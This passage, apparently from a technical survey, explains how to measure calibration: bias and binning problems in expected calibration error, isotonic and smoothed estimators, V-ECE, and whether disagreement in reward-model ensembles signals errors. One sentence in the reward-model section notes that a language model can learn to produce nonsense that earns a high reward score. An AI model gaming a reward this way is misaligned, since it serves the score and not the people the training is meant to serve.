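Repeated runs of one model have the same training and often find the same articles, so ten runs provide much less separate evidence than ten people with different sources. Averaging lowers the Brier score by V, the variance of the runs' forecasts, so the drop in score gives a rough measure of how much the runs differ. V is about 0.004 for o3 and 0.010 for GPT-5.1, which means that runs on the same question typically differed from their mean by about 6 percentage points for o3 and 10 for GPT-5.1.

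Disagreement this small cannot explain why o3's forecasts needed such a large exponent. If its runs had been calibrated and the averaged forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, averaging would have raised the slope of outcomes against forecasts only from 1 to about 1.05. The individual runs were probably underconfident already. Alur and colleagues describe this as hedging and suspect that it comes from training on human ratings. In one example, o3 was asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the next month. Its reasoning gave the record a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but it then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

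Extremizing can correct hedging that all the runs share, even if no run has evidence that the others lack. But the right exponent then depends on the model, and a value that suits o3 may be wrong for a newer model that hedges less. This could explain the different result for GPT-5.1, although the questions and possibly the type of forecast also differed.

Extremizing the average makes other shared mistakes worse. Suppose every run relies on the same misleading article and gives a probability of 0.8 to events that happen only half the time. The average is also 0.8, with an expected Brier score of 0.34. Squaring the odds raises the forecast to 0.94 and worsens the expected score to 0.44. More runs would not help, because they would repeat the mistake.

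Adding a source with different information can help more than adding runs. On a harder set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues found that the Brier score fell sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to 15. Their system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, while a weighted average with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. A second source does not always help, however. On 76 easier market questions, the system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when combined with the price.

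Agreement on a single question does not show whether forecasters share their evidence. Ungar and colleagues suggest that no correction may be best when everyone gives the same forecast, and Neyman, commenting on Sevilla's article, expects less extremizing to be appropriate when forecasts vary less. Yet the two doctors' identical forecasts justify a more confident one. Their forecasts for many patients would be more informative. Frequent differences between two calibrated doctors would show that they had different evidence. If their forecasts always matched, the second doctor would add nothing.

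## What reliability diagrams miss, from small test sets to reward models

A reliability diagram can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, or hide real errors. Both problems complicate comparisons between an ensemble and its members, because averaging changes the accuracy, confidence and number of predictions in each bin at once. The diagram also doesn't show how much the members disagree, which many engineers use as a warning of errors. In a 2022 test on reward models, which predict what people prefer, the predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement was a poor guide to errors.

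### Sampling noise

The accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right with probability q on each of the n predictions in a bin. By chance alone, the expected distance between measured accuracy and confidence is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,q(1-q)}{\pi n}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions with 0.8 confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin still averages about 0.06 with 25 predictions and 0.01 with 1,000, because of sampling noise. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of these gaps, so a bin where accuracy is too high does not offset one where it is too low. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected ECE above zero.

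Noise inflates the measured gap less when the real gap is large, because chance then lowers the measured gap almost as often as it raises it. The table shows the expected measured gap for an underconfident model that is right 80% of the time.

| Real gap | Measured gap, 25 predictions | Measured gap, 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

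With 25 predictions in a bin, a model with a real gap of 0.05 looks only slightly worse than a perfect one.

If 10,000 predictions fall evenly into 15 bins with an accuracy near 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 1.2% from sampling noise alone. With 1,000 predictions it is about 3.9%. The noise is smaller where accuracy is close to 100%, and at 98% it is about a third as large. Wu and Gales tested their DenseNet-121 ensembles on 10,000 images, so the differences among those ECEs, which ranged from 1.56% to 1.71%, could easily be due to chance. Wen and colleagues found that adding mixup to deep ensembles raised ECE from 0.78% to 6.15%, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

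Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias with simulated models whose true calibration error they could calculate. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from those curves. The standard estimate was systematically too high for perfectly calibrated models, and the bias shrank as the real error grew. In a separate simulation, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. The team squared the gaps before averaging them, so these thresholds do not apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

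### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Wider bins reduce the noise because they contain more predictions, but they also let gaps of opposite sign cancel. Suppose two models each make 500 predictions with confidence 0.82 and 500 with confidence 0.88.

| | Accuracy at 0.82 | Accuracy at 0.88 | ECE, bins 0.1 wide | ECE, bins 0.05 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.03 |

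Model B is underconfident on predictions made with 0.82 confidence and overconfident on those made with 0.88. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 combines the two groups, and its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so model B looks perfectly calibrated and ranks first. Narrower bins separate the groups, and model A then ranks first.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true one. With limited data, noise pushes the estimate up, and this bias becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of predictions. An ECE can therefore be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the size of the test set but also depends on the model, so no fixed number suits every comparison.

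*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that ECE with fixed bins varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins ranged from 5 to 50. The test used artificial data with an ECE of about 0.43, far higher than that of most trained classifiers, so the variation may be different for real classifiers. Still, many of the corrected ensembles in the earlier experiments differed in ECE by less than 0.02.

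Narrower bins cannot separate groups that have the same confidence. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.75 to 50 clear photographs and 50 blurred ones, and is right on 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones. Its accuracy at 0.75 is 75%, so it meets the definition of calibration, although it is underconfident by 0.15 on the clear photographs and overconfident by 0.15 on the blurred ones. To find such errors, one has to draw a separate diagram for each group, as Rahaman and Thiery did when they sorted images by their distance from the training data.

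Small changes in a model's predictions can also cause a large jump in its calibration error. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance every day. These forecasts are calibrated. Now suppose the forecaster instead gives 50.1% on the days when it will rain and 49.9% on the others. It always rains after a forecast of 50.1% and never after 49.9%, so the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. In practice, binned ECE shows the jump only if a bin edge lies between the two values. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies how serious this discontinuity is.

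### Errors in the other classes

A classifier's reliability diagram shows only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a model gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "toad" 0.1 on each of 1,000 pictures, of which 600 show cats, 100 dogs and 300 toads. Its ECE is 0, but its probability for "dog" is 0.2 too high and its probability for "toad" is 0.2 too low. Someone using these probabilities to estimate the number of toads would expect 100 instead of 300.

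One can instead measure the calibration error for every class and average the results. Wu and Gales point out that this can give misleadingly low scores when there are many classes, because most classes rarely occur and get a probability near zero on most images. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives its predicted class a probability that is 0.1 too high, and the other 999 probabilities are too low by equal amounts that add up to 0.1. The average error per class is then only 0.0002.

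With more than two classes, a model can be calibrated for every class and still have miscalibrated confidence. For example, a class may get a probability of 0.4 on many images, where this is the highest probability on half of them and the second highest on the rest. If 0.4 is 0.1 too high in the first half and 0.1 too low in the second, the class is calibrated at 0.4 overall, but the model is overconfident when it predicts that class with confidence 0.4.

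The probabilities of the other classes also matter for ensembles, because they affect how confident the members' average is.

### Equal-sized bins and corrected estimates

Image classifiers often make most of their predictions with a confidence near 1, so bins of equal width put most predictions in the top bin and leave few in the others. An alternative is to choose the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tested, most of all on the CIFAR datasets, where confidence was most concentrated near 1. It doesn't remove the noise, and gaps between confidence and accuracy can still cancel within a bin.

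A bias-corrected estimate subtracts the noise that one would expect in each bin. The expected square of a measured gap is the square of the real gap plus the variance of the measured accuracy. Subtracting an estimate of that variance gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

If a bin has 25 predictions, a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.80, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0067. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0033, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.06 instead of 0.10. If the mean confidence were 0.76, the result would be negative, because a gap of 0.04 is smaller than expected from chance.

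Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins automatically. Their method increases the number of equal-sized bins until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number before that happened. It assumes that a model's accuracy does not fall as its confidence rises, and treats any fall as noise. The automatic method was more accurate than the bias-corrected estimate for models with realistic errors, but less accurate for perfectly calibrated models.

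The choice of estimate affected which correction looked best. The team compared temperature scaling with two other corrections on ten image classifiers, and judged the choices against their best estimate of the true error, which itself came from fitted curves. Choosing by standard ECE matched the best correction by that estimate for three of the ten classifiers, while choosing by the automatic method matched it for seven.

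### Error bands and isotonic diagrams

A consistency band shows how far a calibrated model's curve could depart from the diagonal by chance. Drawing one involves simulating outcomes many times from the model's own probabilities, so that a prediction with confidence 0.8 is right in 80% of the simulations, and computing a curve each time. The band marks the range that contains, say, 90% of these curves. For a bin at 0.8, it extends about 0.13 above and below the diagonal with 25 predictions and 0.02 with 1,000. A point outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band instead surrounds the measured curve and shows where the true curve is likely to lie.

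Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, combine such bands with a diagram that needs no choice of bins. To show why that choice matters, they use 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp peak near a forecast of 0.25.

Their diagram uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls and lets the data determine where the bins begin and end. The method sorts the predictions by probability and merges neighboring groups whenever the group with the lower probabilities has the higher observed frequency. Suppose five predictions, in order of rising confidence, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third violate the order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.5. The fitted values are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

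One of the Niamey forecasts used the share of 52 simulations that predicted rain as the probability of rain. The isotonic diagram put forecasts from 0.17 to 0.38 in one group and forecasts from 0.40 to 0.81 in another. It rained after 12.5% of the forecasts in the first group and 48.1% of those in the second, so forecasts near the top of either range were much too high.

The constraint reduces noise, but it also smooths over any real fall in accuracy. The bands also assume that cases are independent. Rain on consecutive days often has the same cause, so 86 days may contain less information than 86 independent cases would, in which case the bands are too narrow.

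### Smoothed errors

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a weighted average. They subtract each predicted probability from its outcome (1 or 0). At every point on the horizontal axis, they average these differences, giving the most weight to predictions close to that point. The smoothed error is the resulting curve's average distance from zero, with more weight where there are more predictions.

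The method sets the smoothing width equal to the calibration error it produces, so a model with a smoothed error of 0.05 gets a width of 0.05. As Lane notes, the user has no settings to choose. In the rain example, the smoothing gives forecasts of 50.1% and 49.9% almost equal weight, so the error stays close to zero instead of jumping to 0.499.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that the smoothed error, like binned ECE, indicates good calibration even for a useless model that always predicts the overall frequency. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed diagrams made it hard to compare two correction methods because they do not show how far the predictions separate easy cases from hard ones. It recommends plotting this property, which it calls sharpness, together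 with calibration.

Proper scoring rules avoid the problem because they reward separating the cases, but the total score does not show whether a model is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to split any such score into parts. They correct the probabilities with the fitted curve and count the improvement in the score as miscalibration. They measure how well the model separates the cases by how much the corrected probabilities improve on a constant forecast.

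### Seventeen estimators compared

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) still described the choice among estimators of calibration error as unclear when data is limited. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared 17 estimators on two-class problems. They used the predictions of 176 real classifiers but drew new labels from a fitted model, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error. For half the classifiers, it was below 0.012.

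Their own estimator, V-ECE, avoids the upward bias by splitting the test data. It fits a correction on four fifths and records whether the correction raises or lowers each probability. On the remaining fifth, it averages the outcome minus the probability where the correction raises it, and the probability minus the outcome where the correction lowers it. Moving a probability the wrong way tends to reduce the result, so noise in the correction lowers the estimate on average instead of raising it.

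The table shows results for the ordinary calibration error. The last column gives the share of pairs of models on the same dataset that each estimator ranked correctly.

| Estimator | Typical estimate divided by true error | Estimates above the true error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bins of equal width | 1.33 | 88% | 85% |
| Isotonic curve | 1.40 | 93% | 85% |
| Smoothed error | 1.43 | 87% | 84% |
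| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 78% |

Bins with equal numbers of predictions had a ratio of 1.21, somewhat better than bins of equal width. The smoothed error and the isotonic curve avoid arbitrary bins but did not reduce the upward bias. The bias-corrected estimate, which applies only to the squared error, had a ratio of 0.97. When the team used isotonic regression to split the Brier score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues propose, the miscalibration part was typically more than four times too large.

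V-ECE was closer to the true values than ordinary ECE but worse at ranking models. Berta and colleagues explain that an upward bias does not change the ranking if all the models share it. Still, ordinary ECE identified the best-calibrated of eight models 59% of the time, and V-ECE 32%. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators tested, but its estimate was only about 70% of the true error summed over all classes. Estimates from the only earlier method in that comparison were typically 2.3 times the true error.

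V-ECE also gives separate values for overconfidence and underconfidence. This is useful for ensembles because some in the earlier experiments were underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others. All these results come from models for tabular data, and errors in image classifiers may follow different patterns.

### Comparing an ensemble with its members

The bias in measured ECE may differ between an ensemble and its members. An overconfident network puts most of its predictions in the top bin, so the accuracy measured there is precise. Averaging lowers some of these confidences and spreads the predictions over more bins, with fewer in each, so noise can add more to the ensemble's ECE than to a member's.

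Even an exact ECE can give a misleading ranking. The earlier example of two independent clues shows why.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Halved Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Ensemble, plain average | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Ensemble, temperature of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.118 |

The plain ensemble has a much worse ECE than a single member. Its Brier score is better because it separates the pictures on which the clues agree from those on which they don't. After temperature scaling, the ensemble and a single member have about the same ECE, although the ensemble's probabilities are much more informative.

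A single fitted temperature can also reverse a ranking on real data. Wu and Gales's uncorrected LeNet ensemble had a much higher ECE than a single LeNet, but the corrected ensemble had a lower ECE. Correcting the single network could lower its ECE too, so a fair comparison has to correct both. Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt and ViT swapped ranks after such a correction.

Ashukha and colleagues compared log losses after temperature scaling, although this score still depends heavily on accuracy. Their approach suits engineers who have labeled data to fit a temperature. For engineers who must use a model as it is, the log loss before scaling matters more.

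### Reward models and human preferences

Disagreement among an ensemble's members could provide information that a reliability diagram lacks. Two predictions with a confidence of 0.7 fall in the same bin, but the members may agree on one and differ widely on the other. If disagreement indicates errors, engineers can have a person check the second prediction.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this idea on models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. Such a reward model gives each summary a score, r₁ or r₂, and converts the difference into a probability:

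$$P(\text{first summary preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Developers use reward models to train language models because collecting a human judgment of every output would be too expensive. However, a language model can learn to produce nonsense that gets a high score. A reliable measure of the reward model's uncertainty could help prevent this and could also show which human judgments are most worth collecting.

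Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Gleave and Irving replaced each copy's last layer with a randomly initialized one, then trained the whole network on about 93,000 human comparisons, mostly of computer-written summaries of Reddit posts. They also gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, chosen at random for each member, to make the members differ more.

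With ten bins, the reliability curves lay close to the diagonal, including on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Calibration improved with larger models and more training data. The models matched people's choices on only about 62% of the Reddit test pairs, so a calibrated model had to give many probabilities fairly close to 0.5.

Gleave and Irving then used the ensemble to choose which pairs to learn from. They selected one pair from each random group of 16 and obtained the human judgment for it, up to a total of 4,096. One method selected the pair on which the members disagreed most, and another selected the pair with an average probability closest to 0.5. A third chose a member at random and selected the pair for which that member predicted the highest reward. None of these methods was significantly better than selecting pairs at random.

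A probability near 0.5 can mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has not learned enough. One more judgment adds little in the first case. Disagreement among members should distinguish the two, because members that have learned the true probability would all give about 0.5.

### Disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probabilities to test this directly, so they trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' probabilities with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth.

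The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from about 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the predictions exactly by error. At 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error rank. Larger models did slightly better, and the random weights made no significant difference.

An ensemble can be well calibrated despite this weak correlation. Suppose every member predicts a 0.7 probability that people will prefer the first summary, for every pair in two equally large sets. People prefer it 50% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. The overall rate is 70%, so the predictions are calibrated, but they are off by 0.2 in each set. The members' disagreement is zero throughout, so it doesn't reveal these errors.

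Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a network learn from few human judgments, but also makes the members likely to share mistakes. Gleave and Irving contrast this with work by Christiano and colleagues, who found that choosing by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Most earlier ensemble research used networks trained from scratch.

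The same similarity may help explain the good calibration. If members disagree little, averaging hardly lowers their confidence, so an average of calibrated members stays close to calibrated. Gleave and Irving did not test either effect. Doing so would require a comparison with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. They also studied only summaries, and results may differ for other language tasks.

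They suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might provide adequate estimates, but a rough calculation makes this doubtful. If the members' probabilities follow a normal distribution, an estimate of their variance has a relative error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. So 42 members already remove most of the noise in measuring disagreement. If all the members share the remaining errors, adding more members of the same kind would not reveal them.

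### Later tests of reward-model ensembles

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward models that shared even more. All ten used the same language model, Gemma-2B, and differed only in a small final layer, with 20,480 trainable parameters across the ten layers. The models still disagreed on pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, which the paper interprets as evidence of real differences in what they had learned. However, disagreement between members does not necessarily indicate which predictions are wrong.

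*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a more favorable result for models that judge the individual steps of a solution. It combines disagreement among final layers with the prediction's own uncertainty and finds that the two measures complement each other. The result may differ from Gleave and Irving's because the correctness of a step depends less on taste than a preference between summaries does.

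*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods, including two kinds of ensemble. One trains several small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the other gives each member its own small adjustments throughout the language model. Both average the members' rewards, which corresponds to averaging logits instead of probabilities. The study trained the models on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

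All four methods had similar calibration, with ECEs below 0.1. This is a loose limit, since the clearly underconfident ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094. The study also scored the methods on how often they were confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong. No method was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already learned to predict preferences.

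The result suggests that engineers should choose the starting model before the uncertainty method. It does not settle whether ensemble members from one pretrained model are too alike, because the study neither measured the correlation between disagreement and error nor combined separately pretrained models.

### Shared errors in other ensembles

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested ensembles that predict how objects in a scene will move, with members that all receive the same fixed features from one pretrained network. For predictions one step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, so disagreement can still be informative when members share a starting point. The correlation fell to about 0.2 for predictions 11 to 15 steps ahead. The one-step correlation was higher than in Gleave and Irving's ensembles, but the tasks and measures of error differ too much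 for a direct comparison.

The study also found that mixing short and long predictions can make disagreement look more useful than it is. Disagreement and error both grow with the number of steps, so mixing raises the correlation between them. In the mixed data, the number of steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A fair test has to compare predictions of similar difficulty. Abe and colleagues did this and found that disagreement on unfamiliar images added little to a single network's uncertainty.

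*Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models from different pretraining families that simulate users. Disagreement among the models was a good guide to errors in estimated differences. A randomly chosen invalid estimate had more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time, and 88% with only one model from each family. For absolute levels, the figure was about 16 percentage points lower.

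The likely reason is that the models shared many of their errors. About 58% of the variance in error was common to all of them, so disagreement could not reveal it. Of this shared variance, 65% came from errors that were the same in every country. Such errors cancel in a comparison between two countries but remain in each country's estimate. Using separately pretrained models, as Gleave and Irving suggest, may therefore make disagreement more informative, but they can still share errors.
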